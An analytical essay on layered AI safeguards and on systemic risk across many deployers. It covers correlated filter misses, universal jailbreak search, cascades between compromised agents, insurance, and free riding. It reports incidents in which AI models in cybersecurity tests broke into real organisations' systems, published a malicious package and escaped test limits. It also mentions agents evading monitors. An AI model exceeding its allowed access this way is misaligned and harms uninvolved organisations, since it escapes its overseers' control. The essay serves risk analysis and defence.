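Most of the numbers come from expert judgement. In the invented example, the 10% of novices who persist for a year account for almost two thirds of the added risk. If 20% persisted for a year, and correspondingly fewer gave up after a month, the added risk would rise by 63%. Surveys of experts are unlikely to settle whether the share is 10% or 20%, because the difference is small and nobody has observed these people. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

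The safety case also assumes that red-team members are more competent on average than individual novices. Even if that is true, it may not be enough, because one discovery can spread to everyone. If one person would need 200 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and search times are exponentially distributed, the first of 1,000 people searching independently would find one in about 12 minutes on average. Continuous red-teaming is meant to catch jailbreaks that spread this way, but it can't do so until the red team finds them.

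In the simulation, a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack. A widely publicised one might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, in which case the three months would be too long. The method also fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, since the developer could not respond in time. Clymer and colleagues leave those threats as an open problem.

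A developer can choose pessimistic values wherever it is unsure, and the paper argues that all six assumptions of its risk model can be made conservative. But too much pessimism produces false warnings and unnecessarily burdens the developer.

### Is one strong layer better than several weak ones?

Some critics of defence in depth for AI consider studies of miss correlation irrelevant, because such studies often measure how layers fail on cases that weren't chosen to defeat them. An intelligent attacker can search for cases on which all the layers fail, however rare those cases are in ordinary use. The critics would rather have one layer that withstands attack than several that a capable attacker can get past with little extra effort.

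Extra protection can even do harm. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding redundancy to improve nuclear security can backfire.

An invented example shows when the critics are right. Two weak layers, A and B, face three types of request, and their misses are independent within each type:

| Type | Share of ordinary demands | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by both | Missed by one strong layer |
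|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49.5% | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Second | 49.5% | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Third | 1% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 31% | 31% | 1.4% | 5% |

The two weak layers together miss less than a third as many ordinary demands as the strong layer does. Their misses have a correlation of −0.39, so both miss the same demand less often than they would if their misses were independent. But an attacker who discovers the third type gets past both weak layers 25% of the time, five times as often as past the strong layer.

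Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each layer separately for each type of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks. The designer can then choose layers that are strong where the others are weak, which they call tailored diversity. Suppose the deployer adds a third layer that misses 60% of the first two types but only 10% of the third. If its misses are also independent within each type, the three weak layers together miss at most 2.5% of any type, half the strong layer's rate.

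For a deployer that expects attacks, lowering the joint miss rate for the worst category matters more than lowering the average over ordinary demands. But an attacker may find a fourth category that nobody has listed.

How much effort another layer adds for an attacker depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. Someone who had to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server would need about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. A software defect that all the servers share would remove nearly all of that extra effort. If one corrupted server could mislead the rest, having 13 would make the system easier to attack than having one. Similarly, a second AI filter adds little effort for an attacker if the same attack beats both filters.

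The UK AI Security Institute's experts tested real systems and eventually broke every stack, which gives the critics some support. But the results also make the critics' advice hard to follow, because they include no example of a layer strong enough to rely on alone. The institute says progress on biological misuse followed the addition of more layers, but it also mentions better safety training and faster fixes. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much developers invest in them. Neither its tests nor FAR.AI's compare one strong layer with several weak ones built on the same budget.

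The objection is weaker when nobody is trying to defeat the layers. A coding agent that misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong branch is not searching for gaps, so correlations measured on ordinary actions can still help estimate how often such accidents get through. Those correlations would no longer be reliable if the agent itself began trying to evade its monitors.

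## How does total risk change when many organisations deploy AI?

A deployer may accept a system that it expects to fail once in 1,000 years. If 1,000 deployers do the same, the public can expect about one failure a year on average. The more causes of failure the deployers share, the more likely their systems are to fail at the same time.

### Separate causes and a shared cause

Suppose each of N deployers has a probability p of a serious failure in a year, and their failures are independent. None of them fails with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so, as with repeated attempts on one stack:

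chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

expected number of failures = N × p

If 1,000 deployers each fail independently with probability p = 0.001 per year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and the expected number of failures is one. About 37% of years have no failure, another 37% have exactly one, and the other 26% have two or more.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 deployers run the same model with the same filters, and can fail only through one shared flaw, which has a 0.001 chance of causing a failure in any year. Each deployer's risk is unchanged, and the expected number of failures per year is still 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. But the deployers now all fail together, in an average of one year out of 1,000.

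Most real cases fall between fully independent and fully shared failures. The beta factor, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, also applies to deployers. If each deployer has a 0.001 chance of failing and beta is 0.1, each has a 0.0001 chance of failing through the shared cause and a 0.0009 chance of failing separately.

| 1,000 deployers, each with a yearly risk of 0.001 | Separate causes | One tenth shared | Fully shared |
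|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When deployers share a tenth of their risk, the chance that at least one fails hardly changes, but a year with ten or more failures becomes about 900 times as likely. An inspector who assessed each deployer separately would find the same risk of 0.001 in all three cases.

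### Which pattern does more harm?

Some harms are bounded, meaning each failure does a limited amount of damage and the total is the sum of these amounts. If there is an average of one failure a year and each costs $1 million, the average cost is $1 million a year whether the causes are separate or shared. A shared failure may cost somewhat more in practice, because 1,000 deployers would need the same specialists in the same week.

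When a single failure can cause a catastrophe, the risk is much higher if failures have separate causes than if they share one. Suppose one harmful answer is enough for someone to build a biological weapon. Across 1,000 deployments, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 63% if failures have separate causes and 0.1% if they all share the same cause, since another 999 failures at the same moment add little. If all the available systems were equally reliable, the public would be safer from this harm with one shared system than with 1,000 different ones.

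A shared cause becomes the greater risk when a catastrophe requires many failures at once. If a payment network can cope with ten failed banks but not with 100, separate causes will almost never bring it down, while the fully shared cause has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year.

An insurer must be able to pay claims in its worst year as well as in an average one. Suppose it has sold $1 million of cover to each of the 1,000 deployers. If the harms have separate causes, a reserve of $5 million covers the claims in all but about one year in 1,700. If they all share one cause, the insurer might pay nothing for centuries and then owe $1 billion. Insurers call this build-up of exposure to a single event "accumulation risk", and it can make a harm uninsurable even when the average loss is small.

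### When a few deployers carry most of the risk

Deployers have different incentives to protect their systems, so their failure rates probably differ widely. Suppose 950 of them have a yearly risk of 0.0001 and the other 50 have a risk of 0.01:

950 × 0.0001 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.095 + 0.5 = 0.595 expected failures a year

The 50 weak deployers are 5% of the total but account for 84% of the expected failures. Halving the risk at those 50 would prevent 42% of expected failures, while halving it at the other 950 would prevent 8%.

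The typical deployer's risk is a poor basis for estimating the total risk in such a population. Multiplying its risk of 0.0001 by 1,000 gives 0.1 expected failures, about a sixth of the correct figure. Random inspections can also mislead, because a regulator that visited 20 deployers would have a 35% chance of missing all 50 weak ones.

A deployer's contribution to total risk depends on how many harmful requests it receives as well as on its miss rate. The public service in the opening section receives two million harmful requests a year and misses 1,000 of them. A hundred small deployers that each receive 200 harmful requests a year, with a miss rate ten times as high, miss 100 in total. A regulator that wants to estimate the total therefore needs both figures for each deployer.

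Insurers may find it hard to tell which customers manage AI risk poorly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the gap is at most suggestive.

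### Why a shared model leaves a floor

In their preliminary monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the mathematics of bank risk to large numbers of AI agents built on the same model. Both work for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but they wrote the monograph in their own names.

In the model, each agent's harm has two parts. One part is separate for each agent and averages 0.15 units. The other is a common shock, such as a faulty model update or an attack that works on every copy. The shock has a 3% chance of occurring and adds one unit to every agent's harm. The expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 × 1, or 0.18 units.

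Nagaraj and Lee then look at the worst 5% of outcomes and take their average, a measure that banks call expected shortfall. In a very large group, the separate harms average out to 0.15 per agent every time, because high and low values cancel. The common shock hits all agents together and cannot cancel. It occurs in 3% of outcomes, so it accounts for three fifths of the worst 5%:

average harm in the worst 5% = 0.15 + 1 × 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.75

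This figure is a lower limit that does not depend on the number of agents, so adding agents cannot reduce it. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, the result was 0.752. Without the shock, the average harm in the worst 5% would approach 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

Nagaraj and Lee chose these illustrative parameters to show the model's structure, and they describe estimating real values as the main unsolved problem. The floor depends heavily on the values chosen. If the shock had a 0.3% chance instead of 3%, the floor would be 0.21, not far above the expected harm of 0.153. The model is good evidence that a shared cause leaves a floor, but it doesn't show how high that floor is for any real group of deployers.

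A second version of the model covers irreversible harm. In its numerical example, the floor is 0.304 when the shock can reach every agent and falls to 0.157 if it can reach only half of them. Preventing the dangerous action also lowers this floor, but monitoring has no effect because the model assumes it acts only after the harm. Nagaraj and Lee concede that this result weakens if a review can block some of the actions in advance. Output classifiers and the judge in Claude Code's auto mode do act in advance, so their misses still affect the total risk.

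The chance of a shock may depend on how many deployers share a model. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and earns $1,000 from each deployer it works on. It loses money against 50 deployers but makes $900,000 against 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee find that the floor rises with the number of agents when the attacker's gain grows with that number but the cost does not. The earlier comparison gave each deployer the same risk of 0.001 in every case, so it understates the risk for shared systems that face deliberate attack.

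### When one failure causes others

Deployers can also fail together because their systems are connected. An agent that someone has compromised may pass the problem on through shared passwords, tools or documents. The branching ratio is the average number of other agents to which each compromised agent passes it:

branching ratio = connections per agent × chance that the problem crosses a connection

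If each agent has ten connections and a compromise has a 5% chance of crossing each one, the ratio is 0.5. The first compromised agent leads to an average of 0.5 more in the next round and 0.25 in the round after that, so the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two agents. If the chance is 20%, the ratio is two, and each round of compromises is about twice the size of the last until few uncompromised agents are left.

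The threshold is one. Below it, outbreaks stay small however many agents there are. Above it, an outbreak either dies out early or reaches a share S of the whole group, where b is the branching ratio:

S = 1 − e^(−bS)

e^(−bS) is the chance that none of an agent's connections brings the problem to it. For b = 2, S is 80%. Outcomes change abruptly around the threshold. At a ratio of 0.9, the problem reaches ten agents on average, whereas at 1.2 a large outbreak reaches 31% of the group, or 310 of 1,000 agents.

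Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits the damage. With a ratio of two and eight equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most about 10% of the agents. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every group still reaches 80% of the agents, the same share as without the groups.

Agents that read one another's messages have a second kind of connection. A compromised agent can persuade another to take a harmful action without exploiting any flaw in its software. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, the technical connections have a ratio of 0.8 and the messages a ratio of 0.4. Neither would cause a large outbreak alone, but their sum of 1.2 is above the threshold. Adding the ratios assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can then spread the problem through both kinds of connection. If it can spread the problem only through messages, the higher ratio determines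 whether a large outbreak can happen, and 0.8 is below the threshold.

Using different models may not be enough to prevent common failures either. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress. They cite an experiment in which language models followed the crowd less than financial professionals had, though the models' behaviour changed with their instructions. Nagaraj and Lee call the idea that models copy one another more under stress a conjecture, and nobody has tested it.

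The threshold of one also applies only to models where agents connect at random. If thousands of real agents depend on a few tools or suppliers, a compromise of one tool or supplier could spread much further than the average number of connections suggests. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network.

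Control over the connections between agents depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, separates three settings. An organisation that runs every agent can cut any connection itself. Organisations that share a platform need common rules. The open internet has no central authority, and some failures that arise between agents there are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

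### How losses accumulate for insurers

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If 800 of the 1,000 deployers were split equally among those companies, a failure at one supplier could affect about 267 deployers. The insurer in the earlier example could then owe $267 million from one event, even though a $5 million reserve would be ample if failures were independent.

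An insurer may not know that it has this exposure. Most cover for AI agents is what the industry calls "silent", meaning that it falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies whose prices do not reflect the risk. A customer's policy may not indicate which model the customer uses. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to track AI use across all their policies and model scenarios such as the failure of a single supplier.

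They also advise insurers to exclude losses that are currently uninsurable, such as those from failures at a model supplier. This exclusion keeps the insurer solvent and leaves deployers to bear the part of the risk they have in common with each other.

The worst case in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* starts with about $100 billion of direct damage. Insurers then withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Businesses stop investing, and the economy loses several trillion dollars. The paper gives no probability for this scenario. Several people who worked on it are employed by insurers and brokers, which would benefit from a larger market for AI cover.

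A supplier's market share limits how many deployers its failure could reach, and the number that suffer a loss should usually be smaller. Customers of the same supplier run different versions of its models, with different tools, permissions and filters. A supplier that hosts its model can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once, before most of them have received a request that triggers it. If only a tenth of the 267 deployers suffered a loss, the insurer would owe about $27 million, far less than the $267 million it would owe if they all did, but still more than five times its reserve.

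### One contractor and several developers

In July and August 2026, several AI developers disclosed failures involving the same contractor, a security company called Irregular. It runs simulated hacking exercises to find out what a new model could do for an attacker. The failures happened during these exercises, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they can't be used to estimate how often products fail in ordinary use. They are still a well-documented case of a shared supplier causing trouble for competing companies.

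Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

Four of the six runs involved a fictional company whose name matched a real domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

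On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test by Irregular. The test had the same two faults, an open internet connection and a fictional name that matched a real domain. The Record reports that Meta also said its models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the fault Anthropic had disclosed.

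Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the matching name affected several customers and traces the disclosures to a single test scenario. This is consistent with Anthropic's four runs against the real company. Anthropic says its other two runs were in different scenarios, where the open connection was again the underlying fault.

If a faulty setup by a shared contractor caused failures at three developers, a reliability engineer would record a single common-cause event, with the setup as the root cause and the contractor as the coupling factor. Treating the three failures as independent would make any failure rate calculated from them look better supported than it is, and would understate the chance that several developers fail in the same month.

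The shared fault rarely led to an attack. Irregular reports that it did so in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, though its review covered its cybersecurity tests in general. Once the models had evidence that a target was real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases, but they suggest that the extreme example of 1,000 deployers all failing at once would overstate the damage from this kind of fault.

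In its August statement, OpenAI also describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access. The institute found 19 events in which models from two developers went beyond the limits of the test. Its security monitoring picked up the activity three days after the test began. Anthropic's incidents, the oldest of which dated from April, went unnoticed until late July.

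### What deployers can learn from one another

Having many deployers also has an advantage, because together they see a rare failure sooner than any of them would alone. A deployer with a yearly failure risk of 0.001 would wait 1,000 years on average for its first failure. Among 1,000 independent deployers with that risk, the first failure comes after about a year on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one within three years.

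Similar deployers can also pool their years without a failure. If 1,000 of them each report one such year, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the yearly failure rate at 3/1,000. A single deployer would need 1,000 years without a failure to establish the same limit.

Pooling deployers' records helps much less with a cause that would disable every deployer at once. For such a cause, a clean year at 1,000 deployers counts as only one trial, since all of them would have failed together or none would have. After ten clean years, the upper limit on its yearly probability is still 26%.

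Comparing results across deployers works best for a flaw that every deployer has but that rarely causes a failure at any of them. Suppose a faulty test setup like Irregular's leads to an attack once in 10,000 simulations. A customer that runs 5,000 simulations has a 39% chance of seeing at least one attack. Four such customers who compare their results have an 86% chance of finding at least one among them.

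Sharing the fix matters even more than sharing the discovery. Suppose one flaw gives each of 1,000 deployers a 0.001 chance of failure per year, and their failures occur independently. If they never learn from one another, they can expect ten failures in ten years. If the first failure leads to a fix everywhere within a month, they can expect about 1.1. Deployers with 1,000 different systems would have different flaws, and a fix for one might not help the rest. Sharing a model therefore makes joint failures more likely, but it also makes each fix useful to more deployers.

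One disclosure can quickly lead to other discoveries, as happened in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later and had identified all three of its incidents by the following day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the exploited website on 29 July. The announcement helped even though the causes were different. OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used an open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions themselves.

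Outsiders can learn much less when a company withholds the counts. The Record notes that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents. Outsiders know that the rate was below one in 10,000 but cannot calculate it or combine it with Anthropic's figures.

Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents for insurers, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, and an anonymous reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation. They point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices that helped reduce deaths sharply.

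They also warn that records of AI losses go out of date quickly as the systems change. A large pool partly makes up for this, because 1,000 deployers gather 83 deployer-years of experience in a month, perhaps before the next model update. If deployers report every failure, a month without one would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/83, or about 0.036 per deployer per year.

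## What changes when each organisation chooses its own safety layers?

A deployer partly chooses its own miss rate, because it decides which safety layers to pay for, how strict to make them and when to switch one off. Those decisions depend on who bears the loss if the system fails. When outsiders bear most of it, a deployer that considers only its own interests will buy too little protection. Its choice can also change how much protection other deployers find worth buying.

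### Total effort, the weakest member and the best member

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian studies organisations that would all suffer from the same failure but decide separately how much effort to spend on preventing it. Safety may depend on the sum of their efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. Varian compares the smallest-effort case to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point, and the largest-effort case to a city with several walls, of which only the highest matters.

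In an invented example, a failure would cost company A $100 million and company B $20 million. A unit of effort costs either company $1 million, and after x units the chance of failure is e^(−x). A company acting alone adds effort until the chance of failure equals the cost of a unit divided by its own loss, which is 1% for A and 5% for B.

| Safety depends on | Chance of failure if each company decides alone | Chance of failure that is best for both together |
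|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1% | 0.8% |
| The weakest member | 5% at best | 1.7% |
| The best member | 1%, or 5% if A leaves the work to B | 0.8% |

If the risk depends on the organisations' total effort, A makes all the effort and B free rides, because A has already reduced the risk further than B would choose to. If the risk depends on whichever organisation makes the least effort, A gains nothing by making more effort than B, so B's choice sets the risk for both.

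With ten companies like A under total effort, the chance of failure that is best for the group falls to 0.1%, but the companies still stop at 1% because each ignores the other nine's losses. If a company that would lose only $5 million joins A and B, the risk stays at 1% under total effort but rises to 20% when safety depends on the weakest member.

The order of decisions matters too. Suppose A, a developer, releases a model before B, a deployer, adds its own filters. If A does all the safety work, it spends $4.6 million and has an expected loss of $1 million, for a total of $5.6 million. If A does nothing, B reduces the risk of failure to 5%, and A's only cost is an expected loss of $5 million. A therefore does nothing, and the system has a 5% chance of failure instead of 1%.

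AI harms can fit any of the three cases:

- **Total effort** describes a stack to which both developer and deployer contribute, or a shared collection of known attacks that many companies help to build.
- **The weakest member** sets the risk when one success anywhere is enough, as with instructions for a biological weapon.
- **The best member** matters when one company can find a flaw in a widely used model and give everyone the fix.

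Some harms fit none of them. For example, a coding agent that deletes its own company's files mainly hurts that company, so the company has good reason to prevent it.

### When protection is worth less because others lack it

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyses firms that can pass damage to one another, such as an airline that screens its own bags but also carries bags transferred from other airlines. The same analysis could apply to two firms whose AI agents exchange files.

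Suppose a serious breach costs a firm 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 10% chance of causing a breach in its own systems and a 20% chance of causing one at the other firm. Protection costs 95 and removes both of those risks, but it does not stop damage that arrives from the other firm. The expected costs are:

| | Firm 2 protected | Firm 2 unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 protected | 95 each | Firm 1: 295; Firm 2: 100 |
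| Firm 1 unprotected | Firm 1: 100; Firm 2: 295 | 280 each |

Protection costs each firm 95. If Firm 2 is protected, protection saves Firm 1 an expected loss of 100, so it is worth buying. If Firm 2 is unprotected, protection lowers Firm 1's expected loss only from 280 to 200, a saving of 80, so Firm 1 will not buy it. Both firms may therefore stay unprotected and each face an expected loss of 280, although each would pay only 95 if both bought protection.

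The value of protection falls from 100 to 80 because Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second breach does no further damage. A firm therefore gains nothing from protecting itself if the other firm would have ruined it anyway. If each breach caused additional losses, protection would be worth 100 in both cases, so the model suits catastrophic breaches better than small, repeated harms.

The problem can get much worse in a network where one compromised member can infect all the rest. With the same probabilities and k other unprotected firms, protection is worth:

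100 × 0.8ᵏ

If nine other firms are unprotected, that is only 13. Among ten airlines it would still be about 82, because a dangerous bag can reach only one other plane.

Networks can also tip from one outcome to the other. Suppose protection costs 60. A firm will buy it when two others are unprotected, because it is then worth 64, but not when three are, because it is then worth only 51. If seven of ten firms were persuaded to buy protection, the last three would follow, and all ten would then want to stay protected. If only six were persuaded, the other four would stay out, and the six would have reason to drop their protection. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for tipping among firms that differ from one another.

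### Making each firm count the others' losses

In the two-firm example, a charge above 15 on unprotected firms makes protection worth buying whatever the other firm does. A subsidy of the same size for buying protection would have the same effect.

Insurance works less well because an insurer normally pays for its own customer's losses regardless of who caused them, so a discount for protection reflects only the benefit to that customer. A single insurer that covered every firm would also count the benefit to the others. Making the careless firm liable requires proof of where the damage started, and Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a court had held one party liable to another for failing to invest in protection.

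When the overall risk depends on the weakest member, Varian finds that making a company pay for every failure it causes is not enough, because companies that expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a company that falls below it pays the others' losses. For AI, the standard could be a maximum miss rate on agreed tests.

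Firms can also enforce a standard themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require baggage checks and its members could refuse bags from airlines that did not comply. Deployers could likewise refuse to connect their agents to those of a company that lacks the agreed safety layers. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find, in their model of AI agents, that deployers who decide separately invest too little in preventing irreversible harm, and that the shortfall grows in proportion to how far a failure can spread.

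### The unilateralist's curse

Organisations that care only about the common good can still provide too little protection. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's value with some error. The most optimistic member decides the outcome, so the group takes harmful steps too often even if its members are right on average.

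Suppose 50 organisations run models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Each has a 2% chance of wrongly judging a safety layer unnecessary and removing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one removes the layer is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

If 50 organisations each have a 2% chance of wrongly removing a safety layer, the chance that at least one does is 64%. This is the chance of harm only if one removal is enough to cause it. If the harm required five removals, the chance would be about 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that nobody has a selfish reason to remove the layer. If commercial pressure raised each organisation's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one removal would be 92%.

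Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. One is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow, and people may still disagree. The evidence may also be dangerous to share, for example if it shows how to get past a filter.

Another remedy is for each actor to demand a larger expected benefit before acting, because an actor who is alone in favouring a step has probably overestimated its benefit. Suppose there are four actors and the step is harmful by one standard deviation of their errors. The chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%. In one version of the model, each should act only if it estimates a benefit of at least one standard deviation, which lowers that chance to 9%. For a step that is beneficial by the same amount, the chance falls only from 99.9% to 94%. To choose the right threshold, actors need to know roughly how many others could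 act.

The third remedy is to let the group decide, through existing laws, a new agreement or a majority vote. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines. A national law may move the problem to the international level, where the country with the most optimistic view decides. It is also unclear who should vote. If only organisations able to use a technology took part, those that had judged it too dangerous to develop would have no vote.

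A version of the unilateralist's curse also applies to agreements that any one organisation can block. If a common safety standard needs the consent of all 50 organisations, and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it.

Critics object that unilateral action has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access would probably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress, and that people already understand the dangers where caution is needed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse could have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference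 to authority.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that institutions often catch individual mistakes, as drug trials do when a researcher is too optimistic about a molecule. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he expected future AI to fit all three descriptions.

The critics' argument is most persuasive for AI safety layers that do little except block harmless requests, since requiring a majority to remove such a layer could keep it in place. It is less persuasive for layers that prevent an irreversible catastrophe, because no institution can correct the mistake of removing one after the catastrophe has happened.

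### Misuse can move to the least protected provider

A deployer that strengthens its safety layers may divert attackers to other deployers. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who chooses at random among n identical houses. If one house displays a sign for a reliable alarm, its risk falls to zero and each other house's risk rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1).

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests are spread evenly among five AI providers that each miss 10%, so 100 succeed. Four of the providers then cut their miss rates to 1%. If no one switches provider, only 28 requests succeed. If half the misusers at those four providers switch to the fifth, 64 succeed, and if all of them switch, 100 succeed again. In the middle case, successful misuse falls by 95% at each of the four providers but by only 36% overall.

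Displacement can even increase the total number of harmful requests that succeed. If the fifth provider had always missed 20% of harmful requests, 120 would have succeeded before the change, and 124 would succeed after the other four improved and half of their misusers moved to it.

This argument is theoretical, and its practical importance depends on how many misusers would switch providers. Some may not know which provider is weakest, and the weakest provider's model may be less useful to them. But the differences between providers are large enough to make switching worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the effectiveness of safeguards varies hugely with the provider, the type of request and whether the model's weights are open. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed by a factor of more than 200 across four models, and an attacker satisfied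 with any of them would pay only the lowest cost.

Hidden protection is harder to avoid than visible protection. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on Lojack, a concealed device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it deters theft of other cars too, and the owners who pay for it receive less than a tenth of the total benefit. Undisclosed monitoring of AI accounts could similarly deter misuse at several providers, but each provider would have little incentive to pay for it. Users can see refusals and blocked answers, however, so they can easily compare providers on these.

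Attackers may also switch to a different kind of harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, when detection improves, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort puts more of it into irreversible attacks, where detecting the attack afterwards does not undo the harm.

### Open-weight models and removable layers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers and account enforcement that a hosted service might use, and can fine-tune away its trained refusals. The original developer's joint miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves for someone who wants to misuse it.

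How much this matters depends partly on how capable open models are. The second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models. The UK AI Security Institute, using external data, puts the gap at four to eight months and says it has narrowed over two years. These are general comparisons, so the gap for a specific dangerous skill may differ.

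If an open model matches a closed one after six months, the closed model's safety layers can keep a skill from a determined user for only about that long. They can still stop people who lack the hardware or knowledge to run an open model, and those who act on impulse. The delay is useful if it gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that someone with the skill would exploit.

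Releasing a model's weights is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because one developer's decision is enough to make the model available to everyone, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Release also makes the weakest member harder to regulate, because regulators have to apply a negligence rule or charge to each person who runs a modified copy.

Developers can try to build protection into a model's weights by removing dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but might not survive fine-tuning. Someone with the missing data could train the model on it, so filtering may make misuse harder without permanently preventing it.

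### Can more independent actors make AI safer?

Having more organisations could reduce risk if their different systems don't all fail in the same way, if they compete to be safer, or if they check one another. The benefit depends on whether the safest or the least safe organisation determines the outcome.

Suppose organisations' chances of failure are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. Among four organisations, the best will on average have a 4% chance of failure and the worst 16%. Among 19, those averages are 1% and 19%. Adding organisations therefore helps if the best one can find a fix and share it with everyone, but increases the risk if an attacker can choose the weakest.

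Competition probably improves some kinds of safety more than others. Customers have more reason to pay for an agent that will not delete their files than for a filter that protects strangers from a biological attack, especially if the filter sometimes blocks their own requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes large improvements in safeguards but says that protection still varies across companies, so competition has evidently not brought every provider up to the standard of the best.

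Organisations checking each other can work, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents, but each may leave the checking to others. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) uses a model to show that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because of free riding.

Suppose several companies use the same model, and a careful check by any one of them would reveal a flaw. A check costs $1 million, and an undiscovered flaw would cost each company $10 million. If only one company used the model, it would always check. If two or more use it and each decides at random whether to check, with the same probability, they are in equilibrium when the chance that no other company checks is 1/10, because a check then costs as much as it is expected to save.

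With two companies, each skips the check 10% of the time, and both skip it 1% of the time. With ten, each skips it 77% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks rises to 7.7%. Assigning the check to one company, and paying it if necessary, would work better than hoping one of the ten will volunteer.

### Do extra layers encourage people to take more risk?

People who feel better protected may take more risks, which is known as risk compensation. A deployer that adds a judge model may stop reading its agent's commands or let the agent work on live customer data. Extra protection can also replace other protection. Kunreuther and Heal cite a model by Orszag and Stiglitz in which individuals spend less on security when public spending on it rises. A deployer might similarly drop its own filter when the developer improves the model's refusals.

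The change in behaviour has to be large to cancel the benefit of a good layer. A judge that misses 17% of dangerous actions cuts the number that get through by 83%. If the deployer then gives the agent more freedom, it would have to attempt 5.9 times as many dangerous actions for that number to return to its original level. A smaller increase could also cancel the benefit if the new actions do more damage. Even then, the deployer may have gained, because the agent is doing more useful work at the same risk.

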